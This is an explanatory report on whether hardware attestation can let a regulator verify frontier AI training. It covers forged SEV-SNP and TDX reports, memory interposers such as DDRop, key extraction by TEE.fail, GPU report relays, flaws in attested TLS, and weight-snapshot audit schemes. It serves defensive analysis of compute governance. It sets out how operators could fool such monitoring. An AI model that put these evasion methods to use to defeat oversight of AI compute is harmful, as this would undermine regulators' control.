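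AMD also had early warning of one shared weakness. Schlüter and colleagues credit a 2022 Google review of SEV-SNP with the idea of switching on debugging through the guest record. Nobody had then published a way to corrupt the ownership table, so the record's lack of an integrity check may have seemed harmless. Adding a check would probably stop a host from substituting a measurement or changing the policy. A corrupted table would still be unsafe, because Schlüter and Shinde also used RMPocalypse to insert their own code directly into a running guest.

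The disclosure dates show roughly how often a hidden flaw existed. Schlüter and Shinde reported RMPocalypse to AMD on 3 February 2025 and presented it that October. The same group reported Fabricked on 3 August 2025 and published it in April 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections*. The group reported BREAKFAST on 26 September 2025 and agreed to keep it secret until 12 May 2026. Because these periods overlap, the researchers and AMD always knew of at least one unpublished way for a host to forge SEV-SNP reports between 3 February 2025 and 12 May 2026.

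The researchers had good reason for secrecy, since AMD needed time to prepare fixes. But Schlüter and colleagues point out that cloud providers, who are also the potential attackers, have to learn of a flaw before their customers do so that they can install the patch. Under a compute agreement, the operators of large data centres might hear about a flaw months before the regulator. The regulator would need to be among the first to know, or at least to learn afterwards when each operator was told.

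### How a verifier refuses old firmware

SEV-SNP reports let a verifier exclude machines with known flaws. Each report includes version numbers for the security processor's firmware and the main cores' microcode. The chip derives its signing key from these numbers and its own secret, and AMD provides a separate certificate for each combination. An operator that reinstalls old firmware gets the key for the old version, so it can't pass off the resulting report as coming from the new version.

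The verifier sets a minimum for each number and rejects a report if any number is below its minimum. This works only if AMD raises a number whenever it fixes a flaw that could let someone falsify reports, and the verifier then raises its minimum. The numbers describe AMD's own components and do not identify the boot firmware from the motherboard's maker, which the operator may have changed.

A forged report should still show the true version numbers, because the published attacks changed guest records and left those numbers and the signing key alone. This is least certain for BREAKFAST, which gave the researchers access to the whole configuration network. They used only publicly documented settings for fear of damaging the machine, and nobody has shown what the undocumented ones would allow.

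Updating the firmware without a restart could leave another gap. RMPocalypse, Fabricked and Mior corrupt the ownership table at start-up, and a fix that protects start-up would not repair a table already corrupted. If the host could install the fixed firmware while the server kept running, later reports would show the new version even though the host still controlled the table. A careful verifier would therefore also require evidence that the server had restarted since the update.

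A strict minimum can shut out honest operators while fixes are still reaching servers. AMD dates its security processor firmware for Mior to 12 August 2026. When the attack became public in November, AMD still planned to give server makers the accompanying platform firmware in December, at least three and a half months after the first fix. The makers then have to adapt and release it, and each operator has to install it.

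During such a period, a verifier that requires the complete fix would reject almost every affected server, while one that accepts the old version would rely on reports that a host can forge. A cloud customer can wait before sending any sensitive data, but a regulator overseeing a months-long training run would have to order a pause or find other evidence. An agreement should specify in advance which the regulator will do.

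### What a report signed before a fix is worth

A report from vulnerable firmware still shows that a genuine AMD chip running that firmware signed it after the verifier sent the nonce. It shows which software ran only if the operator could not have exploited the flaw.

Let c be the regulator's estimate, before it sees the report, of the chance that the operator ran unapproved software. Let p be the chance that an operator doing so could forge the report. Assume that an honest operator always passes and that a dishonest one passes only by forgery. After a successful check, the chance that the operator ran unapproved software is

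c × p / (c × p + 1 − c)

If c is 10%, the chance falls to zero when forgery is impossible and to about 2.2% when p is 20%. When p is 100%, the chance stays at 10%, and the regulator has learned nothing about the software from the report.

Before a flaw becomes public, p depends on whether the operator found it or heard of it early. A small company probably did neither, but a state or a large laboratory with its own security researchers might have done either. After publication, p is close to 100% for any capable operator with an unpatched machine, because the researchers released the code for RMPocalypse and Fabricked.

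RMPocalypse affects every generation of AMD processors that supports SEV-SNP, so the flaw may have been present from the beginning. If it was, hosts could have used it for about four years before anyone reported it. The regulator can't repeat the old checks, because the contents of the servers' memory are gone. Both forgery and debugging leave the report looking normal, and the guest can't detect them.

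For this reason, a regulator should keep the complete reports, not just a record that each one passed. When a new flaw becomes public, the regulator can use the version numbers to find the affected reports. If a training run began on vulnerable firmware in March and finished on fixed firmware in September, the later reports would not make the earlier ones trustworthy. The regulator would need some other record of what those servers did while their firmware was vulnerable, such as their electricity use.

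## Physical access combined with control of the software

Firmware updates can stop a host from forging reports with software alone, but an operator can also open the server and change its hardware. The cheapest way is to add an interposer, a small circuit that sits between a processor and its memory and reads or alters the traffic between them. Someone can install one in minutes, and the operator's software can then use it to do things the processor would otherwise block.

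Confidential computing treats physical access and control of the software as separate problems. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, explain that AMD's design distrusts whoever runs the hypervisor but trusts whoever houses the machine not to attack the hardware, and that in today's clouds these are usually the same company. A cloud customer can accept this assumption because a provider can restrict access to its server rooms and would risk its business by secretly rewiring servers. The assumption makes little sense for a regulator, since an operator willing to install a malicious hypervisor would probably also be willing to tamper with the hardware.

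### Why encrypted memory may be out of date

Anyone with physical access to the machine can reach the wires between the processor and its memory. A TEE's encryption hides the data on those wires but doesn't show that the data is current. Suppose a program stores the number 4 and later replaces it with 5. If the new value never reaches the memory, the processor will read the old ciphertext and correctly decrypt it to 4. De Meulemeester and colleagues call this a lack of freshness, which affects Intel's TDX, the server version of SGX, and AMD's SEV-SNP.

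Adding a check value doesn't solve the problem by itself. The processor could use a secret key K to compute a tag from the address a and the data d:

tag = MAC(K, a, d)

MAC stands for message authentication code, which works like a hash that only the holder of K can compute. An attacker can't produce a tag for data of their own, but the old data still has its old tag, and the two still match. The processor therefore has to include a counter n that goes up with every write:

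tag = MAC(K, a, n, d)

The attacker could still replay the data, tag and counter together, so the counters need protection too, but there are too many to keep on the chip. *SecScale* (2024) describes how early SGX processors arranged them in a tree, in which each node held counters for the nodes beneath it. Only the root had to stay inside the processor. To replay an old value, an attacker would also have to replay every node above it, including the root, which the attacker could not change.

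Such a tree adds more overhead as the memory grows. Johnson, Makaram and colleagues (2025), in *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms*, a paper that Intel first published in 2021, explain that each additional level covers eight times as much memory but requires more memory traffic. The memory SGX could protect grew 2,048-fold, from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte. The tree would have needed four more levels, because three would multiply the coverage by only 512. In early SGX, according to *SecScale*, the tags and counters took up 32 of the 128 megabytes set aside for protected memory. At the same rate, they would take up 256 gigabytes on a server with 1 terabyte.

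Intel dropped the integrity tree and added defences against software attacks with less overhead. A marker in memory shows whether protected code wrote the data, and a check at start-up confirms that no two protected addresses map to the same memory location. But Johnson and colleagues concede that the new design guarantees neither integrity nor freshness against hardware attacks. It guarantees secrecy only if the attacker sees the ciphertext once and can't watch the data change.

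### Why repeated values are visible

The reason for that condition is that the encryption is deterministic. For a given key K, address a and value d, the processor always produces the same ciphertext:

c = E(K, a, d)

Because the address is an input to the encryption, the same value has different ciphertexts at different addresses. But if a program writes the same value to the same address twice, the ciphertext is the same both times. An observer who sees the ciphertext at an address change and later change back knows that the old value has returned.

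This reveals a lot when a field has only a few possible values. The observer can learn which ciphertext corresponds to which value, building what Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) describes as a dictionary for translating ciphertext into plaintext. No dictionary could cover every possible secret key, but signing software often processes a key a few bits at a time, using each group to choose an entry from a small table. With 4-bit groups, the table has only 16 entries, and recognising which entry the software used reveals those 4 bits.

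Including the counter n in the encryption would prevent this, because the ciphertext would then change with every write.

Several cheap attacks on memory protection preceded the two main ones below. BadRAM used less than $10 of equipment to make a memory module appear larger than it was, which let researchers fake AMD attestation reports (ITPro, *Researchers claim an AMD security flaw could let hackers access encrypted data*). WireTap used an interposer on DDR4, an older type of memory, to recover the key that signs SGX reports (eSecurity Planet, *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness*). Battering RAM also worked on DDR4. Its $50 interposer behaved normally at first and redirected memory addresses later (The Hacker News, 2025), so a check at start-up would miss it.

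### TEE.fail and the extracted key

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company van Schaik disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that reads the traffic to DDR5, the memory in current servers. In *TEE.fail*, a poster about the work, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) note that earlier research had put the cost of equipment for this kind of attack at around $170,000. They built theirs for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and simple soldering irons.

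They tested it on Intel machines with the attestation status "UpToDate", which indicates to a verifier that no security updates are missing, and extracted the key used to certify a machine's attestation keys. Anyone with this key can certify their own attestation key and use it to sign any SGX or TDX report, even on a computer without a TEE.

The result on AMD was narrower. The researchers extracted signing keys from a program inside a confidential virtual machine, but did not show that they could extract the chip's attestation key. The AMD processor had a feature that hides ciphertext from the hypervisor, but it does not hide ciphertext from someone reading it from the wires.

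The researchers also ran GPU workloads without any protection while passing attestation for Nvidia's Confidential Computing, which extends a TEE to the company's GPUs. In the system they attacked, the verifier relied on an Intel report for the virtual machine and an Nvidia report for the GPU. They forged the Intel report and then presented a genuine Nvidia report from another computer as their own, so they did not need to break Nvidia's signing key. This relay worked because the verifier had no other evidence that the GPU belonged to the machine it was checking. An operator could use the same method to show a regulator a properly protected GPU while training on different ones.

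The researchers also attacked Secret, a blockchain network whose computers all store the same master key inside an SGX enclave. They obtained the key by attacking a single computer, which gave them access to the whole network's secrets. A regulator that put one signing key in every monitored server would run the same risk.

### DDRop and the forged measurement

TEE.fail can only read memory traffic, but DDRop, which appeared in September 2026, can also stop data from reaching the memory. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) calls it the first active interposer attack on DDR5 and the first to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system. TEE.fail's equipment had to slow the server's memory, which an administrator might notice, but DDRop's interposer runs at full speed. The parts for each interposer cost $159 in a batch of ten,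 not counting development and assembly.

The interposer discards selected writes and hides the resulting error from the processor. TDX relies on the old contents of memory being gone once its firmware clears it. De Meulemeester and colleagues discarded the firmware's writes when it tried to blank the tables that determine which memory a guest can reach. Entries they had prepared stayed in the tables and gave their own guest access to all of the server's memory. As in the attacks on AMD, they could then replace the guest's launch measurement with that of an approved program, and Intel's firmware included the false measurement in a valid report.

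TDX has a default mode and a stronger, optional mode called cryptographic integrity. In the default mode, the researchers could also switch on debugging in someone else's guest and read its memory. The stronger mode would prevent this because the two guests have different keys. It does not prevent the forged measurement, because the attacker changes the record of their own guest, under that guest's key. The stronger mode therefore protects a cloud customer from other people's virtual machines but doesn't help a regulator when the operator owns the guest.

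DDRop also interferes with protected virtual machines on AMD processors, but the team reports forging attestation only on TDX.

The cost would hardly deter an AI company. If each server holds eight chips, the 10,000-chip training run in the earlier example needs 1,250 servers. Parts for 1,250 interposers, one per server, would cost about $199,000 in total, and installing them at ten minutes per server would take about 208 hours of work. The company's main difficulty would be keeping the technicians from revealing what they had done.

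### Forged measurements compared with stolen keys

DDRop requires an operator to alter every machine that will produce a false report, while TEE.fail requires an attack on only one machine, which could be a server in a rented office.

| | Forged measurement (DDRop) | Extracted key (TEE.fail) |
|---|---|---|
| Where the operator can produce false reports | Only on an altered server | On any computer |
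| What the operator can falsify | The guest's launch measurement | Everything except the identity of the chip whose key it is |
| Physical evidence | An interposer in each server | None once the operator removes the interposer |
| What stops it | Removing the interposers | Revoking the key |

Because each AMD signing key belongs to one firmware version, stealing an old key doesn't normally give the operator a current one. The chip begins with a secret root seed and hashes it repeatedly to get a secret for each version:

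s(v − 1) = H(s(v))

Someone who has the secret for version 5 can calculate the secret for version 4 but not for version 6. This protection fails if someone obtains the root seed. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) obtained it without physical access on EPYC Milan, the first AMD server processors with SEV-SNP. They started from old firmware with a flaw that AMD had disclosed in 2021. With the root seed, they could forge a report for any firmware version, so accepting only the latest version would not have protected a verifier.

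A manufacturer can revoke the certificate for a stolen key, after which verifiers should reject anything signed with it, but somebody has to discover the theft first. A signature made with a stolen key looks like a genuine one, and an operator that has extracted a key from its own processor won't report it. The regulator might notice the same chip appearing to be in two servers at once, but only if it kept a register of chips. Asad and colleagues explain that AMD also lets cloud providers use signing keys whose certificates don't identify the chip. A regulator should refuse reports signed with these keys, because it could not match them to its register.

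Revocation doesn't repair the hardware either. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them a microcode update can't change the memory encryption. If Intel issued the processor a new key, the operator could extract that too. Intel could revoke the keys of every affected processor, but this would also shut out honest operators. Reports signed before the theft would still be sound, but the regulator would rarely know when the theft happened.

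### Whether physical attacks count

Intel and AMD do not accept that these attacks show a failure of their products. Intel maintained after TEE.fail that such physical attacks are outside the scope of its protections. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for not planning mitigations, as does its *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* for another attack on a server's memory.

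AMD has nevertheless released fixes for some physical attacks. After BadRAM, it added a start-up check for two addresses that lead to the same memory, and attestation reports now show whether the check has finished. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists firmware updates from December 2025 for an attack that could have let someone run their own code on the security processor. AMD described the updates as an extra precaution and still considered the attack out of scope.

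Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, rejects the exclusion, arguing that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". De Meulemeester and colleagues note that companies sell confidential computing as protection from the cloud provider itself. They list people who might get the brief access that DDRop needs, such as a dishonest technician, someone who tampers with the server during delivery, or an official with the legal power to demand access. Chuang and colleagues found that many blockchain projects use TEEs so that they don't have to trust whoever owns the computer.

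The manufacturers are right that they never promised this protection. Intel had published the limits of its design four years before TEE.fail. But the manufacturers exclude the case a regulator has to worry about, in which the same party has physical access to the hardware and controls its software.

### Remedies

Restoring the tree of counters would address both attacks. If an interposer dropped a write, the old data would no longer match the current counter. Including the counters in the encryption would hide when values repeat. But this would require new processors and slow down memory for every customer, including the many who trust their data centre.

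A design with less overhead might use a tree only for the most sensitive records, such as launch measurements and the tables that control access to memory. This could prevent DDRop's forged measurement, but the operator could still make an approved program use out-of-date data after the program passed attestation.

Servers already in use need protection external to the processor. A tamper-evident seal could show that someone had opened a server, but technicians have to open servers to replace failed memory modules, so an inspector might have to attend each repair. A seal also can't reveal an interposer installed before the inspector sealed the server.

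Inspectors could instead open a random sample of servers. If a fraction f of the servers contain interposers and the inspectors open n of them, the chance of finding at least one interposer is about

1 − (1 − f)^n

If 50 of the 1,250 servers contain an interposer, f is 4%, and opening 74 servers gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. The inspectors would have to arrive without notice, because the operator could remove an interposer almost as quickly as it installed one. They would also need to recognise a memory module modified to include the circuit.

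Inspecting the data centre is much less useful against a stolen key. The operator could extract the key before installing the processor there, or use a key from a machine unknown to the regulator. Chuang and colleagues write that some blockchain projects are adopting checks that a machine is in a secure location and accepting reports only from a list of approved processors. A list would make keys from other processors useless, but the regulator would also have to be sure that nobody had extracted the keys of the listed ones. To ensure this, the manufacturer could ship processors directly to inspectors, who would watch the installation and seal the servers.

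Even this would not protect against theft of keys from the manufacturer. Johnson and colleagues explain that Intel keeps a copy of a root key from each processor so that it can issue certificates. A foreign government that relied on reports from these processors would therefore have to trust Intel to keep those copies safe and not to misuse them.

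## Attesting an AI accelerator and tying the report to one machine

Accelerators, usually Nvidia GPUs (graphics processing units), do most of the computing in an AI training run. Recent Nvidia GPUs can sign their own attestation reports, which are good evidence that the GPU is genuine and runs Nvidia's firmware. A regulator also needs to know which software controls the GPU and which server it is in, and both answers depend on the server's main processor.

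### How an Nvidia GPU attests

Each GPU has its own attestation key, and a chain of certificates links that key to Nvidia. A developer set out the exchange in a question on Nvidia's forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, and the steps agree with the checks in Nvidia's *GPU Claims*:

1. The verifier creates a nonce, and software on the server passes it to the GPU's driver, the program through which the operating system controls the GPU.
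2. The driver requests measurements from a small processor inside the GPU, which returns them in a signed report that includes the nonce.
3. The verifier checks that the GPU's certificates lead back to Nvidia and that Nvidia has not revoked them. A firmware identifier in the certificate must also match the report.
4. The verifier checks the signature and the nonce.
5. It compares the measurements with the reference values for that version of the firmware and driver.

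Nvidia publishes the reference values in files it signs, each containing SHA-384 hashes for a particular version, according to its *Reference Integrity Measurements (RIM) Guide*. Nvidia keeps the files outside its customers' infrastructure, so someone who breaks into a customer's systems can't change them. This is an advantage over boot firmware, where a regulator might have to take reference values from the operator's own machines.

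Nvidia also runs a cloud service that, according to its *Introduction* to the Remote Attestation Service, compares a GPU's evidence with the reference values and returns the result in a signed token. Nvidia collects IP addresses and the GPU's unique identity through the service, and a government might not want an American company to know which GPUs it was inspecting. The government could make the comparison itself with Nvidia's local verification software, but it would still depend on Nvidia for reference values and to learn which certificates have been revoked.

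A genuine GPU can fail these checks. On some Hopper GPUs, the generation that includes the H100, Nvidia dealt with faulty memory by permanently switching off the affected channel. This changed the GPU's measurements, and older drivers did not recognise the change as legitimate, so attestation failed. Garrett's machine had the same kind of false alarm, but in this case the manufacturer had diagnosed the fault and published an explanation.

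### What the report leaves out

Version 3.0 of Nvidia's list has 31 detailed claims, but most record the result of a verification step, such as whether the signature was valid. Only a few describe the GPU itself. These give its model, unique identity, and firmware and driver versions, and whether Secure Boot and debugging are on. One optional claim lists the GPU's connections to switches.

The claims don't include whether the GPU is in its confidential mode. According to Nvidia's overview of its attestation services, attestation verifies that the hardware is operating in a secure, isolated environment, so the measurements may reflect the mode indirectly. A regulator should find out whether and how they do before relying on them for this.

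The claims in the report also do not describe the workload. They do not identify the model being trained or its data, and they do not count operations. A GPU halfway through a prohibited training run could produce the same report as an idle one. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the H100 already has counters for operations, memory accesses and power. But they are accessible through firmware, and Nvidia designed them for debugging. Ansari considers them the weakest of three possible bases for metering a hostile operator. Workload certificates would need counters that the chip itself protected and signed.

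### The CPU's part

A GPU runs whatever work its driver sends, so a report on the GPU must be paired with one on the software that controls the GPU. Usually, a confidential virtual machine on the CPU sets up the GPU and encrypts the traffic between them, because that traffic crosses parts of the server that the host controls. The virtual machine also collects the GPU's report and passes it on.

Intel's documentation for TDX describes two independent verifiers, an Intel service for the guest and Nvidia's service for the GPU. The security company CENSUS used both services in *Challenging the Boundaries of CC*, its evaluation of confidential virtual machines with H100 GPUs on Google's cloud.

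Suppose both checks pass. The regulator wants to conclude that an approved program, with launch measurement m, is controlling a genuine GPU. The CPU's report is evidence that the approved program is running somewhere, and the GPU's report is evidence that a genuine GPU is running somewhere. The regulator can connect the two only because it has reviewed the program and knows that the program requests a report from the GPU it is using.

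Suppose the operator has forged the launch measurement, through AMD's ownership table or with an interposer like DDRop's. The guest is actually running an altered program, whose measurement is m\*, and that program can send the GPU any training job. The GPU's report will still be true and pass verification. The altered program could also supply a report from a different GPU. The regulator has therefore lost its evidence about what the GPU was doing, even though nobody has broken Nvidia's signature.

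The driver measurement probably doesn't fill this gap. A GPU has no obvious way to hash the part of its driver that runs on the CPU, so the measurement may cover only the code that the driver loads into the GPU, which is what the developer on Nvidia's forum was asking about. If it covers only that code, the rest of the driver is covered only by the guest's launch measurement, which a dishonest host can forge.

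### A genuine report from the wrong machine

An operator who can forge the CPU's report doesn't need to forge the GPU's, as Chuang and colleagues showed with TEE.fail.

One remedy is to tie the two reports together. CPU reports contain a field that the guest can fill with data of its choice, so the guest could include

H(nonce || GPU report)

The verifier would then know that the guest had this GPU report when it requested its own, but not where the guest got it. Intel's architecture explicitly allows the GPU to be local or remote. The hash links the two reports but doesn't show whether the two chips are in the same server.

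A stronger version would have the GPU sign a hash of the key it shares with the guest to encrypt their traffic. The verifier could then conclude that the GPU was exchanging data with whoever held that key. This would stop an outsider, but an operator running an altered guest could copy the key to another machine.

### Seven ways to tie a report to a connection

The verifier's own connection to a server raises the same problem, and researchers have formally tested the remedies. Most secure internet connections use a protocol called TLS. In the opening handshake, the client sends a public value g^x and the server replies with g^y, while x and y stay secret. Both sides can then calculate the shared secret g^(xy), but an eavesdropper can't. The server also signs the exchange with a private key to prove its identity.

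Attested TLS adds an attestation report, so the client also learns what software is at the other end. Many designs put the report inside the handshake. The guest fills the report's free field with a value meant to tie the report to this connection, and the hardware signs the field without interpreting it.

Muhammad Usama Sardar, a researcher at TU Dresden, led a study of what the guest might put there. Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, present seven choices:

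| What the guest puts in the report | Where it appears |
|---|---|
| The client's TLS nonce | Meta's AI system, originally |
| A separate attestation nonce from the client | |
| The early exporter, a value calculated from the client's first message | |
| The server's public key | |
| Attestation nonce and early exporter | |
| Attestation nonce and server's public key | Cocos AI, Edgeless Systems' Contrast, a Confidential Computing Consortium demonstration, and Meta's later specification |
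| Attestation nonce, server's public key and early exporter | An earlier IETF draft |

They checked each choice with ProVerif, a program that searches for attacks on a protocol while treating the underlying cryptography as unbreakable. The condition was that, for every report r,

if a client accepts r on a connection with secret s1, and a server produced r on a connection with secret s2, then s1 = s2.

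If this condition fails, a client can accept a report that belongs to somebody else's connection. The condition has three versions, depending on which secret s1 and s2 stand for. The weakest uses the shared secret g^(xy), the next uses the key that encrypts the client's part of the handshake, and the strongest uses the key that encrypts the client's data after the handshake.

All seven choices failed because none contains a secret that only the two ends of the connection share. With a nonce alone, an adversary in the middle can pass the nonce to a genuine machine and return that machine's report to the client. The early exporter fails because it depends only on the client's first message and uses nothing from the server. Including the server's public key helps, because the adversary then needs the matching private key, but only while that private key stays inside the guest.

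Sardar and his co-authors proposed a change that would tie the report to the handshake key. They argue that this is the strongest link attestation inside the handshake can provide, because the guest produces the report before the server has proved its identity. The client sends its sensitive data later, under a different key.

### The vendors' replies

OSV's entry for the flaw, *CVE-2026-33697* (2026), covers versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 of Cocos AI, a system for confidential computing on shared data. The flaw affects Cocos AI on both AMD and Intel processors and has a severity of 7.5 out of 10.

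Cocos AI developers Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina acknowledge in *TLS and TEEs* that their design does not meet even the weakest version of the condition. They add that an adversary must first extract the guest's private key, and that the protocol is secure if this key never leaves the guest. They still planned to adopt the proposed change because they did not want to rely on a single assumption.

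Their point about the key is fair, and it makes the attack much harder for an ordinary intruder, but it is less reassuring when the host is dishonest. A host that has switched on debugging through AMD's guest record can read the guest's memory, which may include the private key. A key may also be guessable. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, an IETF draft from September, point to a flaw in which AMD's Zen 5 processors could return poor random numbers while reporting success. Software could use such numbers to create a key, though nobody has shown that this exposed one in an attested connection.

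The same draft records how other vendors responded. Edgeless Systems published an advisory in July. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, archived its demonstration code that month, and a day later an affected IETF draft was withdrawn by its authors. Privasys, which makes software for enclaves, published five advisories on 3 September and the next day moved two of its libraries to attestation after the handshake. Sardar and his co-authors still considered Contrast and Meta's system vulnerable in September. Miladinovic and colleagues note that the security company Trail of Bits had audited Meta's system without finding the relay attack. Sardar attributes this to the audit's lack of formal analysis.

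Anjuna, which sells a competing product, also accepted that the flaw was real. Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, attributes it to how some protocols tie a report to a connection, not to the hardware that signs reports. This is correct, but the distinction also suits Anjuna, whose own design he says already avoids the problem.

Sardar and colleagues conclude that attested TLS is one of the weakest links in confidential computing, partly because its severity score of 7.5 exceeds the 5.9 for Fabricked. The scores are a poor basis for this conclusion, since TEE.fail has no score yet lets an attacker sign any Intel report. A better argument is that simpler mistakes kept turning up in the same code. In August, for example, Cocos AI published an advisory, rated 9.1, saying that its software could accept AMD reports in which the field meant to identify the connection was empty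 or missing.

### Attesting after the handshake

The IETF has a working group on the problem, called Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (SEAT). Its drafts received little early scrutiny. According to the minutes in IETF's *SEAT Working Group meeting*, 7 people at the March 2026 meeting had read the latest draft on attestation inside the handshake, and 19 had not.

The main alternative waits until the handshake is over. Sardar, Fossati and colleagues (2026), in *Remote Attestation with Exported Authenticators*, an IETF draft last revised in November, propose that the guest include

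b = H(public key || e)

The 32-byte value e comes from the connection's secrets and from a request that can contain the verifier's nonce. Both ends of a connection can calculate it. An adversary in the middle has one connection to the client, with value e1, and another to the genuine machine, with a different value e2. The genuine machine's report contains H(public key || e2), but the client expects H(public key || e1), so it rejects the report.

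The proposal was public before the July withdrawal, and four of its six authors also worked on the withdrawn draft. In November it was still an individual submission, not an adopted standard.

Miladinovic and colleagues worried that attesting after the handshake would let some data flow before the check was complete. The November draft requires attestation to finish before either side sends application data. The client can also repeat the check during a long connection, which is not possible with a report inside the handshake. Sardar and his co-authors see this as a reason to drop attestation inside the handshake altogether, since most uses need repeated checks.

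According to the proposal, the protocol by itself guarantees only that the confidential environment knows the identity key. A stronger guarantee requires that the guest created that key and never exported it, that the measurements cover the guest's TLS software, and that only signed code can request a report. An operator who can forge a launch measurement can break all these conditions. An altered guest could give its connection secrets to another computer or request a report containing e1, and the regulator's checks would still pass.

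Even if the guest is honest, the regulator may not know which machine answered. Suppose an operator with 10,000 GPUs, eight to a server, routes every challenge to the same ten approved servers. Each connection is secure and each report is true, but the regulator has learned about only 80 GPUs. The September draft lists a related question from IETF participants about how a client obtains the legitimate identifiers of the processors it should expect.

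Nvidia's reports make this trick easy to notice because each GPU has a unique identity. Across 10,000 reports, the same 80 identities would appear an average of 125 times each. To avoid repeats, the operator would need 10,000 other genuine GPUs to report on, or stolen GPU keys. The regulator would also need a register of the GPUs each operator owns, because an operator with 20,000 could report on half of them and train on the rest.

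### From one GPU to a rack

A large training run needs thousands of GPUs that constantly exchange data. Inside a server or rack, the data often travels over Nvidia's NVLink connections and the switches that join them. Network cards carry the traffic between racks.

Nvidia has extended attestation to many of these parts. *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* covers its sixth-generation NVLink switch chip and several network cards, including the ConnectX-7, ConnectX-8 and ConnectX-9. Nvidia's *Attestation API V3* has separate requests for GPUs and switches. An IETF page shows that the company publishes reference values for GPUs, network cards and switches. The attestation suite also includes software kits for Protected PCIe (PPCIE), a mode for servers with several GPUs.

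These documents are strong evidence that Nvidia's confidential computing can work across more than one GPU, but they do not establish that it protects every connection in a rack. A switch's report can show that the switch is genuine and runs approved firmware, but this does not establish whether the data passing through it is encrypted.

According to Nvidia, each switch tray, the unit that connects the GPUs in one of its rack-scale systems, arrives with an attestation key in a TPM. Attesting the tray therefore depends on the TPM, as it does on an ordinary server, and a regulator would need to know what measures the tray's first firmware and whether anyone can reset the TPM separately from the tray.

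The optional claim about switches could help with the binding problem. It lists identifiers for the physical connections between a GPU and its switches. If the reports from eight GPUs list connections to the same set of switches, and the switches' own reports agree, the verifier has hardware evidence that the eight are wired together. A report from a GPU in another server would not match. The operator could still substitute the reports of a whole server or rack if it owns a spare one. The claim also omits the CPU, so it can't show which guest controls the eight GPUs.

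A regulator cares less about secrecy on these connections than about whether other machines are taking part. A genuine network card with approved firmware can still carry data to a server the regulator doesn't know about, and the card's attestation report would look the same either way.

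## Verifying a training run from hardware reports

An attestation report describes one chip or one virtual machine, but a rule on frontier training applies to a whole training run. To check a limit such as 10^25 operations, a regulator has to establish which chips took part, how many operations they performed and what kind of job they were doing, since the same chips can train a model, answer users' questions or simulate the weather. It also has to establish that the operator declared everything.

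Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, start from the operator's own declaration of its chips and large jobs. The regulator then checks four claims:

1. The declared jobs happened as the operator described them.
2. Those jobs obeyed the rule.
3. The declared chips did no other large job.
4. The operator has no other large group of chips.

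"Large" here means thousands of AI chips working for several months. A dishonest operator will cheat where it is least likely to be caught, so the system is only about as strong as its weakest check. Hardware reports can help verify most of these claims, but they can do little to rule out undeclared chips, because a chip the regulator doesn't know about sends it no reports.

### Snapshots of model weights

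The later proposals draw on a scheme by Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, named after a large language model of the time. It relies on a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A large model's weights don't fit on one chip, so each chip holds a share of them, which changes with every training step. The scheme works as follows:

1. At random moments, the chip's firmware briefly freezes the chip and copies its share of the weights, w, to the host, which saves the copy in the operator's storage.
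2. The firmware computes the hash H(w). It either keeps the hash in memory that only the firmware can write to, or signs it and sends it to a server the regulator trusts.
3. The operator keeps a transcript of every training run, with the data, the settings and intermediate copies of the weights.
4. Inspectors collect the hashes from a random sample of chips. For each hash, the operator must supply a transcript, and the regulator checks, partly by recomputation, that this transcript would have produced those weights.

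If the snapshot times were predictable, the operator could load harmless weights just before each one. The operator stores the full copy but can't replace it, because a different copy would not match the hash. If the operator deleted the copy, it could not account for the hash, and Shavit would treat that as a sign of guilt, as in a financial audit.

The transcript is necessary because one chip's share of the weights is meaningless by itself. Shavit considers it plausible that nobody could invent a second, innocent transcript that leads to the same weights, but this is a conjecture.

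The regulator doesn't have to inspect every chip, because one incriminating snapshot is enough. Let u be the share of the operator's chips that took part in the prohibited run, f the average number of snapshots per chip per day, and T the number of days between inspections. The chance that a randomly chosen chip took part and recorded at least one snapshot is

q = u × (1 − e^(−fT))

Suppose the operator used 10,000 of its 100,000 chips for the run, each chip records a snapshot every ten days on average, and inspectors come every 30 days. Then q is 0.1 × (1 − e^(−3)), or about 0.095. By the same sampling formula as for interposers, inspecting 24 chips gives a 90% chance of finding at least one with a snapshot from the run. This assumes the run continued for 30 days after passing the limit, because snapshots taken before it passed the limit look the same as those of a legal run. Shavit therefore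 promises to detect only runs of at least twice the limit.

He estimated that about 232 inspectors could find runs of 10^25 operations anywhere in the world, slightly fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency employed in 2021. His estimate assumed 10 million chips worldwide, and the number of inspections needed to catch a run of a given size grows in proportion to the number of chips. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia alone shipped nearly 4 million data-centre GPUs in 2023, so the number of chips worldwide is probably much higher than 10 million by now.

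The scheme depends on the host less than an ordinary activity log does, but it still depends on it somewhat. The chip's firmware has to locate the weights in memory, and the operator's program decides where they go. Shavit suggests also recording the program, so that inspectors can check later whether it put the weights where the operator claimed. For chips that can't attest to their firmware, he suggests permanently attaching them to a host processor that would manage the snapshots. The snapshots would then be only as reliable as that processor's attestation. He also found no straightforward way for a chip to distinguish AI training from other scientific computing, so some chips would have to be exempt.

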